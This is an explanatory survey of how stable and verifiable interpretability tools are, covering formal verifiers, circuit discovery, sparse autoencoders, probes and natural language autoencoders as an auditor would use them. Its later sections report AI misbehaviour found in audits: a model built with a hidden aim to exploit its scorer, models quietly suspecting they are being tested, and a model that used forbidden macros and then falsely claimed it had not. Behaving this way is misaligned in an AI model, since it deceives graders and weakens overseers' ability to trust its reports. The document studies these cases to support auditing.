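Here the line is (x₁ − x₂ + 0.1)/2, so the model's output is at most (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 0.05, which never exceeds 1.05. This bound is tighter but still above 1.02, so the verifier can split the region in two. The output is exactly x₁ where x₁ is larger and exactly x₂ elsewhere. Neither can exceed 1, which completes the proof.

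*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the trade-off between incomplete and complete verifiers. An incomplete verifier stops after computing bounds and may return "unknown", while a complete one keeps splitting the problem until it reaches an answer or runs out of time. Neither should report a false claim as proven.

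### Features that force a prediction

Researchers use verifiers to find sufficient explanations, also known as sufficient reasons or abductive explanations. A set of features S is sufficient if holding those features fixed forces the prediction, whatever the other features do. For images, the others usually vary only within a distance ε of their original values:

f(x_S; x̃_rest) gives the same class as f(x) for every x̃ with ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ε

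This resembles feature-addition stability, except that the remaining features take nearby values instead of being hidden or revealed.

The whole input is always sufficient, so the aim is to find a small sufficient set of features. The standard algorithm starts with every feature fixed and releases them one at a time. After each release, it uses the verifier to check whether the prediction can now change. If so, the algorithm fixes the feature again and keeps it in the explanation.

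Suppose a loan model approves anyone who lives in a favoured postcode or has both a high income and no debts. Each of these three features is either true or false, and all three are true for one applicant.

| Feature released | Features still fixed | Can the decision change? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | Income, no debts | No | Leave it out |
| Income | No debts | Yes | Keep it |
| No debts | Income | Yes | Keep it |

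The explanation "high income and no debts" is provably sufficient, and dropping either feature would make it insufficient. But if the algorithm releases income first, then debts, then postcode, it returns "favoured postcode" alone, which is just as valid and smaller. A developer could therefore hide the postcode rule just by choosing the order. To prevent this, an auditor should choose the order or use the verifier to check whether changing only the postcode can ever change a decision.

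*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) releases features in order, starting with those to which the model is least sensitive, which usually gives smaller explanations. This order would not help with the loan applicant, because changing any one feature leaves the decision the same. For every pixel that stays in the explanation, VeriX also returns an altered image that changes the prediction, which an auditor can check by running the model.

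Wu and colleagues tested small networks. On MNIST, a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons took 175 seconds per explanation on average, and the explanations contained 181 of the 784 pixels. They often included blank background, because a white stroke there could change the digit into another. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, a small convolutional network took 854 seconds. Larger convolutional networks took up to 12,935 seconds, or about three and a half hours. With an incomplete verifier, Wu and colleagues could explain a network with 106,416 ReLUs in about two and a half hours. These explanations are still sufficient but may include unnecessary pixels, since the algorithm keeps every pixel for which the verifier returns "unknown".

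Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, reduce the time by first shrinking the network. They merge neurons that behave alike in the region and add an error range to cover what the merging loses. The smaller network outputs ranges that always contain the original network's outputs. If the range for the predicted class stays above all the others, the original prediction cannot change. If the ranges overlap, the tool looks for a counterexample and tests it on the original network. If the counterexample changes the original network's prediction, the pixel must stay in the explanation. Otherwise, the tool separates some merged neurons and tries again.

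| Dataset | Weights in the network | Time on the full network | Time with merging | Allowed change per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.4 million | 208 s | 122 s | 2.6 grey levels |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.2 million | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 0.26 grey levels |
| GTSRB | 0.6 million | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 2.6 grey levels |

For comparison, Bassan and colleagues tested Anchors, a faster tool from the makers of LIME that selects parts of an image by sampling. Its explanations were actually sufficient for 25% of the MNIST images, 3% of the CIFAR-10 images and 17% of the traffic signs.

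The last column of the table, which assumes that pixel values run from 0 to 1, matters as much as the run times. Ordinary image files store whole grey levels, so an allowed change of 0.26 grey levels covers no other image that such a file could hold. The CIFAR-10 proofs are mathematically correct but cover almost nothing an auditor would meet in practice.

The explanation also depends heavily on the size of the allowed change, ε. When Bassan and colleagues raised ε on MNIST from about 1.8 to 3.1 grey levels, the average explanation grew from 59 pixels to 219. If ε is so small that no allowed change can affect the prediction, the explanation is empty. If an auditor compares two models' explanations without using the same ε for both, the differences may reflect ε more than the models.

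Run time would be a serious obstacle for the hospital. The algorithm needs at least one check per feature, and an X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176. At one second per check, a single explanation would take about 14 hours. Grouping the pixels into 196 patches reduces the minimum to 196 checks, though each may take much longer than a second on a large network. A follow-up to VeriX, *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), produces smaller explanations in less time, but it still has to call a verifier repeatedly.

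### Circuits that provably match the whole network

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply the same approach to the network's components. Circuit discovery normally checks a candidate circuit on a sample of inputs, and the circuit may stop matching the network on inputs close to those in the sample. They require a match throughout a region. Let f_G be the whole network and f_C the circuit, with every component outside the circuit held at a constant value α, such as zero. The circuit is input-robust if

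‖f_C(z | rest = α) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z in the region

where δ is the tolerance. The region usually consists of small neighbourhoods around a few chosen inputs.

Verifiers analyse one network at a time, but this condition involves two, so Hadad and colleagues place a copy of the circuit beside the whole network and feed both from the same input layer. This makes a single larger network that produces both sets of outputs, which must not differ by more than δ.

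The two-pixel model shows why sampling can miss a failure. If the circuit leaves out the ReLU and outputs just x₂, both the model and the circuit output 1 at (0.9, 1). But if each pixel can vary by up to 0.1, the region includes (1, 0.9), where the model still outputs 1 and the circuit outputs 0.9, which fails a tolerance of 0.05. Only about 3% of the region exceeds that tolerance, so ten random inputs would miss the problem 73% of the time, while a complete verifier would find it.

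To find a circuit, the algorithm starts with the whole network and tries to remove each component in turn. It removes a component only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit still matches. Hadad and colleagues compared this with the same search using sampled inputs. They used individual neurons as components for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other datasets, including TaxiNet, which consists of camera images for steering an aircraft along a taxiway.

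| Dataset | Sampled: faithful throughout the region | Proved: faithful throughout the region | Sampled: components | Proved: components | Sampled: time | Proved: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 100% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 100% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 100% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 100% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

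The proved circuits score 100% by construction, so the sampled circuits' scores are the informative result. On every dataset, more than half of the sampled circuits failed, although they matched the network on the inputs used to find them. Adding one to three components on average was enough to fix this. Searching for inputs that break each candidate circuit, instead of testing random inputs, might have closed part of the gap with much less computation than verification, but it would not have provided a proof.

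Suppose the hospital's auditor obtains such a circuit and finds that it omits every filter that responds to heart-monitor wiring. If α is zero, the auditor knows that switching off everything outside the circuit, including those filters, changes the outputs by at most δ in the region. But the region contains only images very close to the chosen X-rays. If none of them shows wiring, the proof doesn't cover how the model responds to wiring. Choosing different X-rays changes the example data, and covering that change requires another kind of certificate.

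### Changing what happens outside the circuit

Setting the other components to zero may put the network in a state it never reaches on real inputs. Researchers often use average values instead, but a circuit can depend on that choice too. Hadad and colleagues therefore offer another guarantee, called patching robustness. The circuit runs on a fixed input x, while the components outside it take the values they would have on some other input z. The circuit's output must stay within δ of the network's output on x for every z in the region.

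The construction again stacks the circuit beside the whole network, but runs the network on z and the circuit on x. The network supplies the values of the components outside the circuit. Depending on the dataset, 38% to 58% of the circuits found with zeros passed this test, as did 33% to 63% of those found with averages. The proved circuits all passed and were about the same size, but took 176 to 5,409 seconds to find.

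### When the circuit is minimal

Removing components one at a time can stop before reaching a smaller correct circuit. Hadad and colleagues give an example with six components whose outputs combine by exclusive or, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The whole network computes x₂. One component outputs x₂ and two others output x₁, which cancel out. A circuit of these three components is correct, and removing any one of them breaks it. But removing both copies of x₁ leaves a correct circuit with only one component.

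This problem disappears if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that the one-at-a-time search then returns a circuit with no smaller faithful circuit inside it. A smaller circuit made of different components may still exist. They also prove that faithfulness is monotonic under three conditions:

- The circuit must be both input-robust and patching-robust.
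- The region for patching must contain the region for inputs.
- Any combination of component values taken from different inputs must be one that the network can produce on a single input.

The last condition is very demanding. In an ordinary layered network, each layer's values determine those of the next. The network can therefore reach a state that combines one layer's values from one input with the next layer's values from another only if the next layer has the same values for both inputs. Taken literally, the condition fails for nearly any useful network with several layers. Without it, repeating the search until it removes nothing more guarantees only that no remaining component can be removed on its own, and the number of checks can grow with the square of the number of components. The proof that the circuit matches the network does not depend on minimality, so an auditor can still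 rely on it.

For monotonic cases, Hadad and colleagues also compute a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit. They look for small groups of components that cannot all be missing at once. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each group, so the limit is the size of the smallest set that does. In some runs, the search found a circuit of exactly that size.

### The largest networks verifiers can handle

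The easiest way to follow progress in verification is through VNN-COMP, an annual competition that runs every tool on standard cloud hardware. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on the latest round. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) lists the size of each network tested in the 2025 round. The largest was VGG-16, with 138 million parameters. The image classifiers for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, had 2.5 to 3.8 million. The two vision transformers for image classification had only 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, compared with about 86 million for ViT-B/16, and classified about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

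A network's parameter count can be a misleading guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 tasks allow a change to one pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 pixel values. The difficulty depends largely on how many ReLUs could switch between on and off within the region of allowed changes, and more can switch when the region is wider. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, note that methods based on straight-line bounds can handle networks with millions of neurons, but usually become less effective as the allowed change grows. Methods based on semidefinite programming give tighter bounds, but take too much computation for networks with more than about 10,000 neurons.

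The shape of the region matters too. Smoothing certificates limit the total distance an image moves, so their region is a ball. Many verifiers enclose the ball in a box. For an image with n values, the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 388 times for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Chiu and colleagues' method avoids much of this loss of precision and increased the share of images with proven predictions by 17% to 57.5% on five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. *FocusBranch* (2026) gives exact answers for attacks that change a few pixels by any amount, but only for networks with up to thousands of neurons.

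Memory is another limit, because the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, normally needs the weights and bounds to fit on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the weights between two processors and completed a proof for a CIFAR-100 network. But the tuning values the verifier stores for each neuron took up more memory than the weights, so splitting the weights only partly solves the problem. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, improved the search method instead, and solved up to 57% more problems by looking ahead before choosing which ReLU to split on.

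Verifiers are still far from able to handle language models. The only language task in the 2025 competition used a network with about 4,000 parameters and 30 input numbers. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query a model may have to try every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. Exact verification is therefore practical only when the inputs form a structured set that the verifier can analyse as a whole.

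An auditor should also allow for bugs in the verifier. VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claimed proof is much harder to check. It therefore makes sense to run a second verifier on the most important results.

### What the complexity results imply

Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. Vorobyov and Ilyushin recount that the paper introducing the verifier Reluplex proved this by translating 3-SAT into a verification problem. 3-SAT is the logic problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each with three parts. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which is impossible unless P equals NP. In practice, the difficulty comes from splitting undecided ReLUs into cases, since 100 of them can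 produce up to 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin also conclude that a complete verifier must use a search that takes exponential time in the worst case. NP-completeness does not imply this, so the claim needs a stronger assumption, such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published a separate refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Hardness results that relied on the hypothesis are no longer supported, but those that assume only that P differs from NP are unaffected.

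The refutation does not make large networks easy to verify. To use a faster 3-SAT algorithm, someone would have to translate the network's arithmetic into true-or-false variables, bit by bit. For a network with millions of weights, the resulting 3-SAT problem is so large that even a running time that grows more slowly than exponentially can be far too long.

Hardness results describe the worst case, and a developer can make a particular network easier to verify, for example by training it with a limit on how fast its outputs can change as its inputs change. Chiu and colleagues note that earlier methods for ball-shaped regions already gave tight bounds on networks trained this way. An auditor could ask for such training, but it may reduce accuracy. For transformers, *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that such a global limit interferes with the attention mechanism and yields certificates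 too weak to justify the loss of accuracy.

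## Stability of interpretability tools used on language models

Verifiers cannot yet handle language models, so researchers look for circuits in them by experiment, and the circuit they find depends on the examples they use. Take the prompt "Ann and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a drink to", which a good model completes with "Ann". The researcher pairs it with a corrupted prompt that contains other names. They then run the model on the original prompt, but replace the signal on one connection between two components with the signal it would carry on the corrupted prompt. The importance of the connection is the resulting change in the output:

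S = Y(original prompt, corrupted signal) − Y(original prompt, original signal)

Here Y could be the model's preference for "Ann" over "Tom". The researcher averages S over many prompts and keeps the connections with the largest effects, which form the circuit.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much these scores vary. They first computed S exactly for GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and found that the standard deviation of a connection's score across prompts was often about half its mean. Exact computation takes separate runs of the model for every connection, so researchers usually estimate S by multiplying a gradient by the difference between the two signals. Like a gradient saliency map, this estimate relies on a linear approximation of the model. Its standard deviation was often larger than its mean.

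Méloux and colleagues then built 100 new prompt sets by drawing at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and looked for a circuit with each. They did this for three simple language tasks on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The average overlap between two circuits, measured as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either, was 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their connections. When the researchers paraphrased the prompts instead, the overlap was 0.80, which means equal-sized circuits share about 89%, though this test left out one of the three tasks. Redrawing is probably the harsher test because a redrawn set lacks about 37% of the original prompts. The circuits varied more in the Llama models than in GPT-2 Small, which is a bad sign for using the method on frontier models.

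The researcher's settings can matter even more than the prompts. On a task about predicting a later year, one group of settings produced a circuit of 28 connections in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and another produced a circuit of 10, with only three connections in common. One circuit's output differed from the full model's on 19% of inputs and the other's on 20%, so an auditor could not use this measure to choose between them, and a developer could submit whichever looked better.

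Part of this instability may come from circuits too small to describe the model. On the other two tasks, the circuits in the same comparison had between 3 and 25 connections and disagreed with the full model on more than two thirds of inputs. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit needs an average overlap of at least 0.8 under redrawing to be called stable, but their own circuits averaged well below that.

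According to *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found in 2024 that common measures of a circuit's faithfulness are also sensitive to how researchers run the evaluation.

### Voting on each component

*Certified Circuits* adapts the pixel certificates of some of the same researchers. The runs vote on components instead of pixels, and the procedure alters the set of examples instead of the image. The auditor starts with examples of one behaviour, such as 50 photographs of crocodiles or 100 prompts. The procedure deletes each example with probability p and runs an ordinary circuit discovery algorithm on the rest. It does this 1,000 times, with new random deletions each time. As with pixels, a component is included in the circuit if more than a share τ of the runs select it and excluded if more than a share τ omit it. Otherwise the procedure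 abstains, which also leaves the component out.

The certified radius r is a number of edits to the examples, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one:

r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. To derive the formula, suppose someone replaces r examples. The replacement doesn't affect runs that delete all r of them, because the same examples remain either way. This happens with probability pʳ, so the replacement can change a component's share of the vote by at most 1 − pʳ. A component that starts above τ keeps its majority as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least one half, and solving for r gives the formula.

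With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the two logarithms are −0.598 and −0.511. Their ratio is 1.17, so the certificate covers one edited example. One edit can lower a share of 0.95 to 0.55, which is still a majority, but two edits can lower it to 0.31. To certify 59 edits with the same τ, the procedure must delete about 99% of the examples in each run.

As with pixels, the theorem is slightly overstated. Edits within the radius cannot reverse the majority for or against a certified component, but the method could abstain on that component when rerun on the edited examples, which would drop it from the circuit. A component that narrowly missed the threshold could also pass it after an edit.

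High deletion rates can also leave a run with no prompts at all. With 100 prompts and 99% deletion, this happens in about 37% of runs. Anani and colleagues do not explain what happens in those runs. If the procedure draws again until at least one prompt survives, runs that delete every replaced prompt become rarer, and the formula gives too large a radius. At τ = 0.95, the guarantee would cover 33 replaced prompts instead of 59.

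An auditor also needs to consider who supplied the examples. A radius of 1 protects against one bad photograph out of 50, but not against a developer who chose all 50. The circuits that Hadad and colleagues proved with a verifier tolerate small changes to the inputs, which the radius doesn't cover, but the proofs assume a fixed set of examples.

### What certification did to the circuits

Anani and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers and on GPT-2 Small. On ImageNet, the certified circuits for ResNet-101 classified 95% of images correctly, compared with 83% for the uncertified ones, and were about half the size. The accuracy gain depended on how the discovery algorithm scored components. With two other scoring rules, the certified circuits reached 82%, compared with 80% and 81% without certification. On the transformer ViT-B/16, certification changed accuracy by at most about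 two percentage points.

These accuracy figures do not measure faithfulness. The full ResNet-101 got only 78% right, so a circuit that scores 95% must often give a different answer from the model it is meant to explain. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because they fool standard classifiers, the full model scored 7% and the certified circuits 94%. Anani and colleagues test each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. Keeping only the parts of the model that favour crocodiles makes the circuit more likely to answer "crocodile". The researchers also calculated the ImageNet figures on the same 50 images per class that they used to find the circuits.

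For GPT-2 Small, both kinds of circuit answered every ordinary test prompt correctly, and certification reduced the number of connections by 38% to 75%. The table gives the settings for each task. The IOI task is to complete prompts like the one about Ann and Tom, and IOI-Hard uses longer versions.

| Task | τ | Examples deleted per run | Stated radius | Average prompts left, of 100 | Reduction in connections |
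|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.90 | 95% | 9 | 5 | 58% |
| IOI-Hard | 0.85 | 99% | 42 | 1 | 38% |
| Greater-Than | 0.90 | 99% | 50 | 1 | 75% |

Anani and colleagues chose the settings separately for each task and reported the best ones, so an auditor with a new task should expect somewhat weaker results. The problem of empty runs affects the last two rows, whose radii fall to 24 and 29 if the procedure draws again. Redrawing the prompts as Méloux and colleagues did replaces about 37 of 100, which would then exceed every radius in the table.

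With only 50 photographs per class, large radii left too few images in each run and accuracy dropped. With 1,000 photographs, the certified circuits outperformed the uncertified ones even at a radius of 59. Certification took little extra time. For ResNet-101, 1,000 runs took 2.4 seconds per class, compared with 1.0 seconds for one ordinary circuit. The runs were fast because the algorithm scores each image separately, so the procedure can compute the scores once and average different subsets of them. Without that shortcut, the same job took about 1,000 seconds. An algorithm that removes components one at a time and retests the network after each removal could not reuse scores this way.

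The abstentions may matter more to an auditor than the circuit. For digital watches, the certified components responded to watch faces and dials, while many of those the method abstained on responded to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues count this as an improvement because wrists are not part of the concept, but an auditor wants to know whether the model uses wrists to recognise watches.

The same thing could happen at the hospital if 3 of the auditor's 50 X-rays show heart-monitor wiring and the discovery algorithm selects the wiring filter whenever at least one of the three survives deletion. With a deletion probability of p = 0.6, the algorithm selects the filter in 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, of the runs. This is below the 95% threshold, so the procedure abstains and the certified circuit omits the shortcut the auditor was looking for. Anani and colleagues warn against treating a certified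 circuit as a complete account of a model's behaviour, since it captures only part of the computation. An auditor who uses one should therefore also ask for the list of abstentions.

GPT-2 Small has about 124 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. Anani and colleagues expect their method to extend to larger language models but have not tested it on them.

### Sparse autoencoders

Much of the work on larger models looks at activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer for each token. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation h as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

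z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The list z gives the strength of each feature, and σ sets most of these strengths to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts all the weights so that ĥ comes close to h. Researchers then label each feature based on the text that activates it. An auditor might search the labels for "deception" and check when that feature is active.

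Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from random weights, so researchers can test stability by repeating the training with a different random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* with SAEs of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They found the same problem in three language models. An older type of SAE was more stable than the newer TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features.

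Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a match, defined as a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of up to 46 degrees). On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The high average is probably due more to the small model and dictionary than to the matching rule, because a stricter one-to-one rule gave almost the same matches.

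The features that rarely reappeared also mattered less. These unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing them did little damage to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Automatic labels for unstable features mostly described surface patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of these labels, compared with 11% of the labels for stable features.

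An SAE can be missing a feature without having lost the information. Suppose one SAE has three features that point along the axes of a three-dimensional space. Another could cover the same space with the directions (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3, which are also at right angles to each other. No direction in the second set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any in the first, so all three features count as missing, although the two SAEs can express the same activations. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2, where the unstable features of different SAEs covered much the same region of the activation space even though individual features did not match.

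This is somewhat reassuring for a researcher who wants to reconstruct activations, but less so for an auditor, whose evidence is usually a single labelled feature. The label alone is weak evidence. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on randomly initialised models still received plausible labels, although those models had learned nothing. The auditor can test whether a feature is stable by retraining the SAE. If the feature reappears in all of ten new SAEs, the formula that Jin and colleagues used for feature additions gives 90% confidence that it would reappear in at least 79% of retrainings. A sampled estimate like this seems good enough for an audit, provided that the auditor picks the random seeds.

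### Probes and attribution graphs

A probe is a small classifier that detects one property in a model's activations, such as whether the model is treating a conversation as a test. Most probes are linear. They compute w·h + b, where h is the activation vector and w and b are learned from labelled examples, and classify the property as present if the result is positive.

A linear probe comes with a simple certificate. Its answer cannot change unless the activation moves by at least

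|w·h + b| / ‖w‖

which is the distance from h to the boundary between "yes" and "no". But this covers changes to the activation, while an auditor cares about changes to the prompt. To connect the two, someone would have to prove how far a paraphrase can move the activation, and so verify all the layers that come before the probe, which current verifiers cannot do for a large language model.

A guarantee can more easily cover changes to the probe's training examples. The proof in *Certified Circuits* applies to any yes-or-no decision that depends on a set of examples, not just to votes on circuit components. Linear probes are quick to train, so an auditor could train 1,000 copies on random subsets of the labelled examples, let them vote on each activation, and use the same formula for the radius. Anani and colleagues did not try this. The random seed should matter little, because the usual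 training objective for a linear probe has a single best solution.

An attribution graph traces how a model arrived at one output, using gradients to estimate how strongly SAE features affected it. The graph can therefore inherit instability from both the features and the gradients. Because it explains a single output, nobody has to choose a set of examples, but the explanation may not apply to the next prompt. Even the scores that Méloux and colleagues computed exactly, without gradient estimates, varied widely from prompt to prompt.

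Noisy gradients affect a related tool, the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers using gradients averaged over many positions in a body of text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), researchers at Anthropic, report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions contribute gradients so noisy that they corrupt the average. Their revised lens sorts the activations into clusters, computes a separate average gradient for each, and learns how much weight to give each cluster. In practice, this mostly discards the clusters that give poor readouts. The revised lens found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. The results are preliminary, and they measure how often the lens finds the right concept rather than how much its output changes when the prompt does.

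### Tools that translate activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that Anthropic uses to turn activations into readable text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One receives an activation h and writes a description of a few short paragraphs. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild h. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation close to the original:

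loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖², where z is the description and AR is the model that rebuilds h

The finished NLAs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. This objective does not require the descriptions to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked what the descriptions for Claude Opus 4.6 claimed about the text the model had just read, since those claims can be verified. A substantial share were false, and that share stayed roughly the same throughout training. Claims about broad themes were more often true than specific ones. For example, a description might correctly identify a passage as Korean history but name a source that the passage never mentions.

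The tool writes its descriptions by random sampling, so the same activation can produce different text each time. To deal with this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for claims that recur. They compared descriptions at ten neighbouring tokens and found that recurring claims were more likely to be true. This is like an informal vote, but without a threshold or an error rate. The votes are also not independent, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context and could lead the tool to the same mistake.

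Several other choices affect the results:

- **Layer.** The researchers studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a deliberately implanted hidden aim, which was to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers. An NLA for a layer just before the middle of the network produced descriptions that mentioned this aim. NLAs for a layer two thirds of the way through did not, though they often mentioned individual habits that the aim had produced.
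- **Training time.** Mentions of the aim generally became more common as training went on, but they also spiked about halfway through, for reasons the researchers do not understand.
- **Wording.** A variant of the tool answers questions about an activation instead of describing it freely. Simple changes to the question shifted its scores on the researchers' tests by up to 10% in either direction.

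To measure whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, the researchers read descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the response if any description showed suspicion. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never voiced suspicion in its written output. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

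Yet on a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the tool flagged fewer responses in which the model suspected a test than the researchers found by reading them. The suspicion took up a small part of a long response, and the tool's random sample of tokens often missed it. If 1% of the tokens reveal the suspicion, a random sample of 50 misses all of them 61% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend the measure for comparing evaluations, not for estimating how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

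The tool did help find problems. In an automated test on the Haiku model with the hidden aim, AI agents equipped with an NLA could identify the cause of the model's behaviour without seeing its training data. SAEs did not reliably help. An auditor can check such a lead by other means, so the tool does not have to be right every time. A result that shows no problem is harder to interpret, because the tool may have missed the problem or the auditor may have picked the wrong layer.

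Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer these measurements without a certificate. It is unclear what a certificate for a description would guarantee, since two texts can differ in every word and mean the same thing. An auditor could avoid this problem by reducing each description to a yes-or-no answer, such as whether it mentions being tested, and then applying the sampling method of Jin and colleagues. With 150 random paraphrases of a prompt, the auditor could estimate, to within 10 percentage points and with 90% confidence, how often the answer stays the same. At about 500 tokens per description, that takes 75,000 tokens of output for one position in one prompt. The estimate would describe typical paraphrases and would not guarantee the same answer for the worst one.

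### How laboratories rate these tools

Anthropic has used NLAs in audits before releasing its models. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had inferred early on that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the auditors to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. In another case, when a rigged calculator returned 492, the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance, and the auditors confirmed this with an attribution graph.

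The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's safety tests, also includes a finding from an NLA. The model was told not to use macros in a task, but it used one and added a line stating that it had not. The NLA's descriptions indicated that the model was trying to mislead whoever graded the work, though it never wrote this openly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present all these findings as ways to diagnose behaviour, and do not say that any of them decided whether Anthropic released a model.

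Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term goal of fully understanding how models work, towards research that should help with safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models reveal less in their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out the steps than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but according to Lindsey, these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

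Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to working on problems where they can measure progress by experiment.

Both changes move these teams further from the kind of explanation researchers can currently certify. A circuit is a list of components, so a proof can specify exactly what stays the same. Researchers have such proofs only for models far smaller than those the laboratories release. The text tools work on frontier models, but auditors who rely on them have error rates and cross-checks, with no guarantee about the worst case.

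## What a stable explanation can still get wrong

Suppose the hospital's auditor obtains a certified saliency map for every test X-ray, and all the maps highlight the lungs. The auditor can use the certificates to rule out very faint tampering with the X-rays as the cause, but not to conclude that the model relies on the lungs, because a map can be stable for reasons that have little to do with the model.

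### Saliency maps that barely depend on the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output downwards, and recomputed the maps after each step. By the end, nothing the network had learned was left, so a map that reflected its learning should have changed completely. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but maps from guided backpropagation stayed the same on every network and dataset. So did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps.

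"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports another test, in which a network was trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images. Its guided backpropagation maps differed somewhat from those of a network trained on the true labels, but they still highlighted most of a handwritten digit and would have looked plausible to an auditor.

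Randomising the weights scrambled the signs of the integrated gradients scores almost immediately, but the outline of a bird remained visible in the map after several steps. The outline remains because the method in effect multiplies a gradient by the input. In an image of a handwritten digit, for example, the background pixels are zero, so their scores are zero and the digit stands out even if the gradient is pure noise.

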